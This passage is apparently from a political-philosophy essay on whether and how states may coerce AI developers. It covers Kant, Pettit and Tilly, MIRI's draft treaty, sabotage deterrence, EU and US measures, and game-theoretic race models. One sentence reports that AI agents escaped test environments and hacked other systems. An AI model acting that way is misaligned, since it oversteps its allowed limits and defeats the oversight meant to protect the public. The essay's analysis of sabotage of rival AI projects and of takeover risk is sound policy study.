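In the *First Supplement* to *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant warns that a world state would become a soulless despotism and then collapse, writing that laws "lose in vigor what government gains in extent". He observes that every state would like to secure peace by ruling the world, and he is glad that differences of language and religion hinder this. He contrasts the peace a despot makes by weakening everyone with the peace that separate states keep by balancing one another.

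Kant's warning is stronger if we add the loss of refuge, which he does not mention. The refugees from Nazi Germany who later argued for common control of atomic weapons could do so because they had found safety in countries that Germany did not rule. If a world government became as bad as the Nazi regime, its victims would have no such country to flee to, no foreign army to free them, and no better-run neighbour to compare it with.

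Kant predicted that a world despotism would collapse, and so at least be temporary, because it is hard to govern at a distance. If AI makes it easy to watch and administer distant places, as Hammond expects, such a despotism might last.

Kant's warning gives opponents of enforcement only limited support. Kleingeld (2006) argues in *Kant's Theory of Peace* that Kant kept a world republic with coercive laws as his final ideal, and recommended a voluntary league because he thought it was the only possible way to get there. He objected to forcing states to join, because outsiders who force a state into a federation override the citizens who make its laws together.

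On this reading, Kant has no objection to a treaty that covers only AI and that governments join freely, but he would object if a coalition imposed the same limits on a republic that had refused them. The objection is much weaker when the target is a dictatorship, because outsiders who coerce a dictator are not overriding a decision his people made.

### The kindly master

In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere in his choices at will. He calls being subject to such a power domination, even if nobody uses it. On this view, it matters who controls an enforcing body even if that body never misuses its power.

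His standard example is a slave with a kindly master, who never beats him and lets him spend his days as he likes. The master's kindness makes the slave's life more pleasant but doesn't make him free, because he does everything with the master's permission, which the master could withdraw at any time. The slave therefore has reason to watch the master's moods, flatter him, and keep quiet about anything that might annoy him.

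Hobbes denied that this matters. In chapter 21 of *Leviathan* he says that although the republic of Lucca has the word LIBERTAS written on its towers, nobody can infer that a citizen there has more liberty than a subject of the sultan in Constantinople. Pettit sides with James Harrington, who replied in 1656 that even the greatest official in Constantinople keeps his head only as long as his lord pleases, while the poorest landowner in Lucca is secure under the law.

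Pettit thinks one person can interfere with another without dominating them. A man who wants to drink less might give a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tell him to return it only at a day's notice. If the man asks for the key that evening and the friend refuses, the friend is following the man's own instructions. Pettit thinks laws can work similarly when the people who live under them share control of them equally.

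Suppose an international agency can close any large data centre, and its officials hold office for life and choose their own successors. For twenty years they close only reckless projects. A hospital network that runs its diagnoses on a large data centre has suffered no interference, but it depends on the officials' goodwill, and its directors would hesitate to criticize them in public. By Pettit's standard, the agency dominates everyone who relies on AI, however wisely it behaves.

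Real agencies are less isolated. Governments usually appoint agency heads for fixed terms, and the directors of a domestic regulator have to worry about the next parliament. But citizens have little control over an international official, and those living under dictatorships have even less. In a democracy, each citizen has one vote among millions for a parliament, and the resulting government may have one vote among dozens on the agency's board.

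A right to leave would give each member more control, but it would weaken the restraint. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw at three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. If a ban on superintelligence had the same withdrawal clause, it would dominate its members less, but it would also fail when a member most wanted to break it.

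In *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), Pettit argues for an order in which peoples are safe from domination both by one another and by international agencies. He does not conclude that states should avoid international bodies. Abolishing an agency that enforces restraint on AI developers would not by itself create such an order, because a developer who can risk everyone's life without asking also holds a power that others do not control.

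### When the protector produces the danger

The protection principle tests whether a ruler protects people, regardless of where the danger came from. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), the American sociologist Charles Tilly compares states with gangsters who sell protection. A legitimate protector charges a shopkeeper a fair price for shielding him from a danger the protector did not create, whereas a racketeer creates the danger and then charges for protection from it. Tilly thought many governments behaved like racketeers, because they provoked or invented threats of war and because their own taxes and repression were often the worst threats their subjects faced.

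Hobbes could accept the comparison, because his conqueror earns obedience by sparing people he had threatened. Anyone who finds that unacceptable should add to the protection principle the condition that nobody earns obedience by protecting people from a danger he is producing and could stop producing. A government that paid for a race to superintelligence, then demanded emergency powers because the race was dangerous, would fail this condition.

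Even if an enforcer failed this test, the danger would still be real, and the people exposed to it would still need someone to stop the race. A complete ban would also serve a racketeer badly, because a racketeer needs the threat to continue, and a ban that covered the enforcers' own laboratories would end the programmes that made them dangerous. Tilly's comparison to a protection racket is strongest against schemes in which the enforcer keeps building what it forbids everyone else to build.

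A protector can also exaggerate a danger, as James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, accuses AI companies of doing in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (*Noema*, December 2025). He points out that some of the loudest warnings come from people building the systems they warn about, such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk. By talking of extinction, he argues, they present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that conveniently requires huge investment, light regulation and decisions by a few people. Each company can then say it must hurry because a less careful rival might win.

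O'Sullivan also objects that this talk draws attention away from present harms. Amazon's warehouse software tracks workers' movements and breaks, and content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, watch scenes of abuse for low pay so that AI can learn to filter them. Meanwhile, Britain set up a taskforce on extreme future risks. His best evidence that the companies' talk is insincere is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Employees recruited with talk of saving humanity threatened to leave unless he returned, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within days.

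The episode shows that the board could not restrain the company, but it is little evidence about whether superintelligence is dangerous. A tobacco company would have an obvious motive to fund research on the harms of vaping, and vaping might still be harmful. Yudkowsky and others who want the laboratories closed give the same warning for the opposite purpose. O'Sullivan's argument about the danger itself is that researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades ever since the mid-twentieth century. But repeated premature alarms do not show that the latest one is false, and AI systems have become much more capable since the first alarm.

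O'Sullivan suggests that developers should have to demonstrate safety before they deploy a system, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. But he rejects letting the people who issue the warnings decide what to do about them. A public body with access to the companies' evidence and no stake in their profits would address much of his objection.

### Ball's case against early regulation

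Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, fears the state more than AI companies. He was the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, a May 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he describes himself as a conservative and a classical liberal, someone who wants to leave most things to markets and private choice. He calls the state "a kind of tragic necessity" and opposes pauses, bans and almost all other regulation of AI.

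Ball makes an exception for catastrophic risks, meaning extremely damaging misuses of AI, such as cyberattacks on hospitals and power plants. National defence is one of the main reasons for having a state, and markets guard poorly against very large losses. If someone used an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage, the company, which Ball values at $800 billion, would go bankrupt with more than $4 trillion unpaid. It therefore has too little reason to prevent that part of the loss.

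Ball's other main reason is tactical. Security agencies will not ignore a technology that people can use as a weapon, and he fears that once they understand it they will try to keep the best AI for themselves. He thinks libertarians who deny the risks only delay this. He would rather define the state's role narrowly now and put private institutions between the government and the developers.

Ball has some evidence for this fear. The Department of War declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the two fell out. In *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he also criticized officials for imposing export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice. He objected too to a voluntary programme in which intelligence agencies test models against classified standards before release. Outsiders could not tell whether such a programme was protecting them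 or exaggerating the danger. Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down*, describes the same shift of control towards intelligence agencies, but attributes it to improvisation rather than a plot. If he is right, a state monopoly could arise without anyone choosing it.

These are objections to secret and unlimited control. Ball opposes a ban for a different reason, which is that he doubts AI will kill everyone. When a congressman asked about this in the comments on the essay, Ball replied that researchers had made real progress in getting AI systems to do what people intend. He also expects useful knowledge to remain scattered, because a chipmaker that uses AI agents will insist that they keep its data from competitors. He thinks the returns to greater intelligence are very high but not unlimited. He conceded that an AI might design a disease that could wipe out humanity, so he supports strong biosecurity.

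These are reasons to think the danger is less likely, but none of them rules it out. Ball's argument about Anthropic's balance sheet is even stronger when applied to extinction, since no company could compensate anyone for that. He and Yudkowsky agree that developers have too little reason to avoid the worst outcomes. They disagree about how likely those outcomes are, and no safeguard on the enforcer would settle that disagreement.

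Ball's broader argument is against regulating too early. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, in 2025 that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early rules shape an industry in ways that are hard to undo. He gave the example of open-source models, which anyone can download and run. They might stop a few companies from becoming too powerful, or they might turn out to be terrible, and a strict rule could remove them before anyone knew which. It is also unclear how AI systems will learn new skills on the job. A system that rereads a very long record of its work could be governed much like present ones, but one that continually rewrites itself would pose quite different risks.

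The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that a government waiting for clarity may miss its chance, and that it could pass rules early and improve them with experience. Ball answered that democratic governments are supposed to react to what people want. He also thinks that anyone imposing a forecast on millions of people needs more confidence in it than someone betting on it.

Ball's own record shows how waiting can work. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI, and the next year he supported SB 53, a milder successor. He supported SB 53 partly because OpenAI's release of o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had convinced him that AI would soon surpass people at coding and mathematics.

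In that case, a public release gave him the signal. Ball now expects the most important decisions to come before release, while companies are using new models internally to build better ones. Legislators would then have no public signal to wait for. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments avoid overregulating now but build the capacity to regulate competently later. This addresses Wiblin's worry better than waiting. It requires governments to acquire some of the power Ball fears, though a legislature could still decide whether to use it.

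Ball announced in mid-2026 that he was joining OpenAI to lead a team on frontier AI policy and would stay free to write independently. OpenAI would gain from light regulation, which is a reason to check his arguments, just as self-interest was a reason to check those of the companies O'Sullivan criticizes. But Ball had made most of his arguments before he took the job.

Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* asks how a classical liberal can leave developers alone if some of them expect to create a single power over the whole world. Ball replied that he thought this unlikely. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which changed the world without most people's consent but eventually made it better.

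### Ordinary liberal institutions

In *Liberalism Forever* (Institute for Law & AI, August 2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib offer a more systematic defence of the institutions that Ball wants to protect. They ask whether each of the standard arguments for markets and democracy would still hold after advanced AI and the settlement of space. They cite Karl Marx as a warning. He correctly saw that industry was pushing down wages and concentrating wealth, and concluded that capitalism would have to go, but he did not foresee that voters would demand a welfare state or that markets would create new kinds of work.

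Goldstein and Salib's argument from error correction matters most for enforcement. Democracies let people remove bad rulers and reverse bad policies without bloodshed. Voters don't need to know which policy is best, as long as they can tell that things are going badly and vote the government out. They think this ability to correct errors will become more valuable, because nobody can foresee which policies will work and because a long-lived dictator could keep a mistake in place for centuries.

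They apply the point to the fear that AI could lock in one set of values forever. The best-known account of how this might happen assumes a "dominant institution" with unchallenged military and economic power. No such institution has ever existed, and elections, divided powers and individual rights all work against one. An enforcing body with the strongest army in the world would come closer than any institution has so far, so people who fear lock-in have reason to fear that body too.

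But voters can correct a government's errors only if they survive them. They can punish a government for a recession or a lost war, but not for letting a laboratory kill everybody. Even for smaller errors, voters cannot remove another country's government, so nobody in Brazil can vote out the American or Chinese government. Goldstein and Salib also argue that the harms people do to third parties are almost never worldwide, citing car crashes as an example. Superintelligence would be an exception if its critics are right.

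They use invented figures to show why a good end does not justify seizing power. A small, well-meaning group has a 20 per cent chance of taking over and reaching a future worth half of the best possible one, so its plan has an expected value of 10 per cent. A liberal society certain to reach 45 per cent does far better. Suppose, though, that the liberal society also runs a 20 per cent risk of extinction. Its expected value falls to 36 per cent, still well above the takeover's. A ban that removed the risk would raise that value, provided it made the society's future less than a fifth worse.

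Goldstein and Salib do not reject such a ban outright. They ask whether a centuries-long pause for moral reflection, which some philosophers have proposed, would require bans on AI development, and they worry that it would mean blocking even modest growth. A narrower ban that a legislature passed and could repeal would fit within the institutions they defend. The value of error correction even lends it some support, because voters could lift a ban on superintelligence that proved needless, but nobody could reverse an extinction. That support disappears if the enforcers become strong enough to ignore a repeal.

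## What proposals to restrain AI developers would enforce

Whether an enforcing body would resemble Pettit's slave master or Kant's impartial judge depends on details such as who may order a data centre to close and who hears appeals. The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles. Scher and colleagues republished it in July 2026 in the proceedings of a conference on AI safety and ethics. They admit that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

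### Limits on computation, chips and research

Article I of the draft forbids member states to develop superintelligence or to let anyone in their territory do so. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits the computation used in training. The limits are set in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Developers may not use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model. They need approval to use between 10²² and 10²⁴, and inspectors may monitor the work. Below 10²², anyone may train freely.

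The ban would have applied to much of what the industry was already doing. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10²⁴ operations to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the threshold by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, but further training would be limited to 10²³ operations.

Leaving existing models in use was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now. In 2026 the American government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, according to Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Scher and colleagues concede that if a dangerous model already existed, governments would have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, which would require more invasive measures.

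The draft's second unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip that can do at most 989 trillion operations a second. The draft would require any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a declared facility open to inspection. Few private individuals own that much hardware, though a well-funded university laboratory might.

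The chip rule makes the training rule enforceable. Sixteen H100s running at full speed do about 1.6×10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take roughly a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone evading the rule could reach 10²⁴ in a week with a hundred such groups, if the groups could work together over ordinary internet connections. The draft therefore also restricts research into training a model across scattered sites.

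It restricts other research because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a developer could train a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations with only 10²², an amount nobody has to report. At the same rate, limits set for the methods of mid-2025 are already more than four times too loose.

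According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, the other restricted subjects include more efficient AI chips and methods that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose models. Work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, so governments could monitor them through interviews and whistleblowers. This part of the plan would intrude most on individuals because it limits what scientists may investigate, even if they never use a large data centre.

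The agreement's definitions treat anyone who exceeds the limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, whatever their actual purpose. A company that trained an oversized weather model without permission would therefore be in the same legal position as one that openly tried to build superintelligence. Such presumptions are common in the control of dangerous materials, because inspectors can count chips but can't verify intentions. This matters for the moral argument because the agreement would sometimes coerce people who were not endangering anyone.

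### Who would decide

The United States and China would start as the only members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. Every positive decision would need both countries' support. The council would appoint the director of a technical body that tracks chips, keeps a list of approved training methods and proposes changes to the limits. Either country could veto that body's decisions. In an emergency the director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

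Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, a French hospital that wanted to train a diagnostic model with 10²³ operations would have to report its code and data, use only approved methods, and obtain written permission from an American inspector and a Chinese one, either of whom could refuse. The technical body might exempt medical work, but the hospital could not vote for anyone who made or could reverse that decision. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as realistic because they think no agreement would work without both countries.

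MIRI has also considered a broader arrangement. Another version of the treaty appears on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and under its Article III, a conference of all the member states elects the council. That would give France a vote, though it would hardly be decisive.

A member state could ask for an inspection of another's facilities at short notice, and the two leading powers would keep spying on each other as a further check. A member wishing to leave would have to give twelve months' notice, four times as long as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year the council could act to ensure that the departing state did not keep the means to build superintelligence. This answers the North Korean precedent, but it works only if the departing state cooperates or the other members are prepared to force it to.

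### Force under Article XII

The draft directs each government to have a domestic agency enforce the research limits on its territory. Between governments, enforcement would begin with an inquiry, which the accused state would have five days to answer. If the council confirmed a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls protective actions.

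*Article XII* on the If Anyone Builds It website would let a member state act against any state or group, inside or outside the agreement, if there is credible evidence that the target is trying to build superintelligence or is about to try. Such action could include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, and military attacks on the hardware or the buildings that house it. Except in an emergency, the member state must first try other measures, such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The article invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that provision refers to armed attack. Whether anyone may use force to prevent a disputed danger is a further question.

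The attacker must say publicly what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop, and it must stop when the threat has ended. It may not annex territory or use the attack to overthrow a government. It must keep harm to civilians low where practical, "subject to mission requirements", a qualification that would allow a determined attacker to do them a great deal of harm. The other members promise not to retaliate.

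That last promise matters most between the United States and China, where a misunderstanding would be most dangerous. The draft would deny AI chips to states outside the agreement, but the promise gives no protection against those states because they have not made it.

The council reviews each attack afterwards to decide whether it was necessary, proportionate and properly aimed. The November draft requires unanimity, so a finding against the United States would need American agreement, unless a member had to stand aside in its own case. In 1946 Baruch refused to let any great power veto its own punishment. Scher and colleagues give two powers, but not the smaller members, something close to that veto, presumably because neither power would sign otherwise.

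### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect force to serve much the same purpose without a council. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Schmidt once ran Google; and Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state has two reasons to fear a rival's race to superintelligence. The rival may lose control of the system, or it may keep control and dominate everyone else. Either outcome threatens the state's survival, so the state will disable the project before it succeeds. Because the rival can foresee this, it has less reason to start. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war, and argues that it already describes relations between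 the leading powers.

A government escalates in stages, first spying on the rival's laboratories, then secretly corrupting their training runs or making their chips fail more often. Next it openly launches cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them. After that it might bomb the sites or, as a last resort, threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They also think a state would struggle to protect its data centres by building them underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the site before it opened.

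They want governments to keep the standoff stable. Each should make clear which steps it is prepared to take, build its data centres far from cities, and avoid attacking those that only run consumer services. The threat of sabotage would give each side a reason to admit inspectors, since a state that can show it is not building anything dangerous is less likely to be attacked. The powers would cooperate to keep advanced chips away from terrorists while continuing to compete in chip manufacture and military AI.

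Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium for a Hobbesian reason: "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". This objection does not apply to the MIRI draft, which includes verification and a threat of force.

The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues has no equivalent of the 10²⁴ limit. A state may expect sabotage if any rival believes that its project poses an unacceptable risk, so a developer cannot know in advance what is forbidden. If the sabotage is secret, the developer may not find out afterwards either. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even when the software has no bugs, which helps saboteurs avoid detection. But a laboratory that attributes a disappointing result to chance learns nothing about what its rivals will tolerate. Hughes describes punishment as a public message. Sabotage that nobody notices sends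 no such message, so although it can delay a project, it cannot warn anyone against starting another.

### Which proposal is Hobbesian

Sabotage deterrence matches Hobbes's picture of armed kings watching one another, and its escalation ladder follows his advice in *De Cive* that rulers weaken any foreigners they suspect. Each state judges its own disputes and enforces its own judgments. But Hobbes tolerated this state of war only because it spared the kings' subjects. It would not spare them if one failure of deterrence could kill them all. Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last for decades.

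The draft agreement is closer to Hobbes's remedy. Its members give up a dangerous liberty if others do the same, as his second law of nature requires, and they accept common rules about what counts as a breach. Inspection also reduces the suspicion that, in his view, voids promises between equals. But the council has no army, and either of its two founders can block it. Hobbes warns in chapter 29 of *Leviathan* that dividing the sovereign's power dissolves it, and he would have expected this council to fail at the first serious quarrel between Washington and Beijing.

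If the two powers agreed, they could overwhelm almost any government that defied them, and no one could overrule them. The council would therefore come close to being a Hobbesian sovereign over AI for smaller countries such as Brazil or Indonesia, but it would remain a league between its two founders, lasting only as long as both found it useful. The draft is the more Hobbesian of the two proposals as a way out of danger, but it would put only the weaker states under a common power.

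### Coercion by existing governments

The governments that already coerce AI developers have legislatures and courts, but they have not always involved them. In June 2026, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's most capable class of models and asked OpenAI to delay releasing GPT-5.6. The administration then drew up a framework under which companies give the government access to new models for up to thirty days before release, and decided to keep the framework secret. Tech Policy Press found no published criteria or clear legal basis for the process, and suggested that companies went along because resisting would hurt them more than complying.

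Yudkowsky's test for lawful force is whether people can stay safe by obeying the rules, and a company can't knowingly obey a secret rule. The American government's conduct in 2026 does worse on this test than the MIRI draft, even though the draft discusses military action.

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, meaning those that can do many different tasks, and puts extra duties on the most powerful. As adopted in 2024, the law presumes that a model is in that group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the amount at which the MIRI draft would ban training. Only the European Commission can enforce these rules, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher,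 as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine.

A developer can avoid these powers by giving up the European market, so its consent is more real than that of a citizen who would have to emigrate. But this also limits the law's protection of Europeans, because a model not sold in Europe may still endanger people there. LawAI notes that the definition of a serious incident in the reporting rules fits finished AI products better than the models behind them, so a developer might not have to report a breach that did no physical damage. The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

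On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The investigations would be a hard test of the new powers, because some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research.

Three main bills are before Congress, and none has become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared them in early December in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws. This is a change for the FRONTIER Act, whose original July version promised to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte,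 Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, and the Republican who led the original has not formally joined it.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The licence would come late if, as Ball expects, the most important decisions occur while companies are still using their models internally. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before any internal or external use. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the government set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers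 would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research.

Of the three, the SAFE AI Act would come closest to the MIRI draft's control over development. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill passed, but most of the other measures would not take effect until eighteen months after it passed. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a narrower bill from July that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies.

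The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not passed. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

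Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An American ban would not end the race by itself, but it might still be worth having, since it would end one source of the danger and show other governments that the United States meant what it said in negotiations.

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to halt further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes company leaders' own warnings. If the plaintiffs win an injunction, a company that defies it could face penalties for contempt.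 Suing satisfies Kant's demand that nobody judge his own case, because the plaintiffs must persuade a court before anyone has to stop. But the court would have to decide a question about the survival of humanity under statutes that legislators wrote to address misleading advertising and dishonest trading.

All these measures depend on being able to tell whether a developer has complied. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published by Just Security in November 2026, Martin and Kelly argue that both the development and the deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that people can verify, report and independently audit. Verifiability is a reasonable condition to put on any coercion, because an enforcer that cannot check compliance will end up punishing people on suspicion. A limit of 10²⁴ operations meets this condition easily, but the SAFE AI Act's "meaningful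 human oversight" is harder to audit, since a company could employ people to approve whatever its AI proposed.

The bills also differ over who should do the checking. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent organizations, while the SAFE AI Act has the government test models itself. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes requiring companies to file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own research, and to report any material change within four business days. Such an audit gives a regulator evidence, but somebody else still needs the power to act on it.

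The measures compare as follows.

| Measure | Source of authority | Consent | Target | Penalty | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | Treaty led by the United States and China | Member states agree and can leave after twelve months; outsiders do not agree | States, and through them developers and researchers | Loss of hardware, sanctions, and force as a last resort | Executive Council, after any use of force |
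| Sabotage deterrence | Each state's own power | None needed | Any project a rival considers destabilizing | Covert sabotage, cyberattack, possibly bombing | None |
| EU AI Act (in force) | European legislation | Elected legislators; developers can leave the market | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Fines up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million; limits on sale | Court of Justice |
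| American executive action (in use) | Export-control orders and informal pressure | Companies' reluctant cooperation | Leading American developers | Shutdown or delayed release | No published procedure for the secret framework |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Congress | Elected legislators | Developers of advanced models | Government can block dangerous models | Federal courts, under ordinary administrative law |
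| MONITOR Act (bill) | Congress | Elected legislators | Developers of advanced models | No release without a licence | Federal courts, as above |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Congress | Elected legislators | Developers, including their internal use of models | Halting orders, blocked release, liability for harm | Federal courts, as above |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Congress | Elected legislators | Superintelligence and "precursor" systems | Prohibition, and a pause on advanced development | Federal courts, as above |
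| San Francisco lawsuit (filed November 2026) | Existing California law | Elected state legislators, for other purposes | Five named developers | Injunction, with penalties for contempt | Appeal to higher courts |

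## Whether rivals can hold back without an enforcer

Nearly every measure in that table depends on a penalty. Their designers expect whoever holds back first to end up at the other side's mercy, as Hobbes expected of anyone who kept a promise first in the state of nature. If the designers are wrong, governments could limit AI by agreement alone, without creating a body that might dominate them.

### A race between two rivals

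Suppose two rivals must each decide whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3, in whatever units measure how much it cares about the result. If both race, each gets 1, because they spend heavily and neither gains on the other. A side that races alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. David Levinson (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence, Certainty of Doom, and the Logic of Selfishness*, uses the same numbers for two arrested suspects deciding whether to inform on each other, the case that gives the prisoner's dilemma its name. (He is a transport researcher, and did not write *Law for Leviathan*.)

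A side that races gets 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races too. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. This happens even if neither is foolish or hostile. Promising to hold back makes no difference, because each side still does better by racing when the time comes to keep the promise.

If each side expects a penalty of more than 2 for racing, both hold back, because racing alone then brings less than 3 and racing against a racer brings less than 0. An expected penalty between 1 and 2 is too small, because each side would still race if it thought the other was holding back. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of catching the racer, so better inspection allows a smaller penalty. If inspectors find half of all secret projects, the penalty has to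 exceed 4, and if they find one in ten, it has to exceed 20.

Repetition can partly replace an enforcer. Suppose the two sides face the same choice every year, and each holds back until the other races, then races every year after that. A side that breaks the truce gains 2 in the first year, since it gets 5 instead of 3, and loses 2 in every later year, since it gets 1 instead of 3. Let δ be the weight it puts on each year relative to the year before. The later losses then add up to 2δ/(1 − δ), which is at least as large as the gain when δ is 0.5 or more, so a government that values next year at least half as much as this year has no reason to break the truce. But the truce may not begin, because two sides that expect each other to race will keep racing.

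This threat works only if the betrayed side can still carry it out. Suppose a side that races alone for a year has some chance of winning for good, after which it gets 5 every year. If that chance is one in four, the truce holds only if δ is at least two thirds. If it is one in two or more, the truce fails however patient the rivals are. The Fool, whom Hobbes imagined seizing a crown, could likewise escape retaliation by winning. Whether repeated dealings can restrain a race to superintelligence depends heavily on whether its leaders think they could win it outright.

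### When the race could kill both sides

The model so far leaves out the danger that makes people want to stop the race. Suppose that racing, whether by one side or both, carries a probability q of a disaster that leaves each side with a payoff of −15. Racing alone then has an expected payoff of 5(1 − q) − 15q, or 5 − 20q. When q exceeds 0.1, this is less than the 3 that each side gets when both hold back. The table gives one side's expected payoffs with no danger and with a 20 per cent chance of disaster.

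| Outcome | No danger | q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 5 | 1 |
| Both race | 1 | −2.2 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | −3 |

With q at 0.2, a side that is sure the other will hold back does better to hold back too, even if it faces no penalty and gives no thought to later years. But if it expects the other to race, it does slightly better to race as well, since the disaster may come anyway. This is an assurance problem, in which each party would hold back if it were confident that the others would. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), compare the rivalry between the United States and China to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a rabbit alone. They see avoiding mistakes, such as overestimating the threat from the other side, as one of the gains from cooperating.

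The model also shows how confident each side must be that the other will hold back. At q = 0.2, a side does better to hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 29 per cent likely to do the same. The required likelihood is about 69 per cent at q = 0.12, barely above the threshold, and only 6 per cent at q = 0.5. So the more dangerous both sides think the race is, the less they have to trust each other. Shlomit Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too, and proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would work without trust. On these figures, rivals who both feared the technology might not need very strong brakes.

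They do need to agree about the danger, because one government that thinks the risk is low can start a race that the other would rather avoid. Suppose one government puts q at 0.2 and its rival puts it at 0.05. The rival expects 4 from racing alone, which beats 3, so it will race whatever the first government does. The first government knows this and races as well, although it thinks there is a one in five chance the race will end in disaster for both.

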